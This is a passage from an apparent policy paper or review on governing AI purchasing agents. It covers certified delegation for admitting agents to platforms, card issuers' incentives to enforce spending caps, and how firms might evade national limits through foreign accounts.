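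The paper favors a compromise called certified delegation. A platform must admit any agent that meets checkable requirements, such as clear authorization, revocability, an audit trail and limits on how fast it sends requests, and may refuse any that doesn't. In the simulations this wastes less than either extreme, but the parameter values are assumed, so the results illustrate the argument and are not estimates of how large the gains would be. For autonomy caps, the rule would let a platform refuse Calder's agent for exceeding a declared limit but not merely for being software. A refused company would also need a stated reason and a quick appeal, because otherwise the right to admission would be little help to a firm that can't order supplies this week.

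Weak incentives are a more serious objection, because a card issuer earns a fee on a payment it approves and nothing on one it declines. The chip-card change suggests that shifting losses works better than asking for vigilance. If an issuer had to refund any payment that exceeded a limit it had agreed to enforce, it would have a reason to check. This would protect Calder from its agent, but it wouldn't stop Calder from overspending deliberately, because Calder would never ask for a refund. Only a penalty from a regulator or a network would give the issuer a reason to stop that payment.

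National rules will also differ. If one country set a $1,000 limit and the next set none, companies would have a reason to open accounts abroad, and some agents might move to cryptocurrency instead. A country can reduce the use of foreign accounts to avoid its limit by applying the limit to every company based there, wherever the account is, as tax authorities do when they require people to report foreign accounts. It would then need foreign banks to share records, which took tax authorities years of negotiation to arrange.
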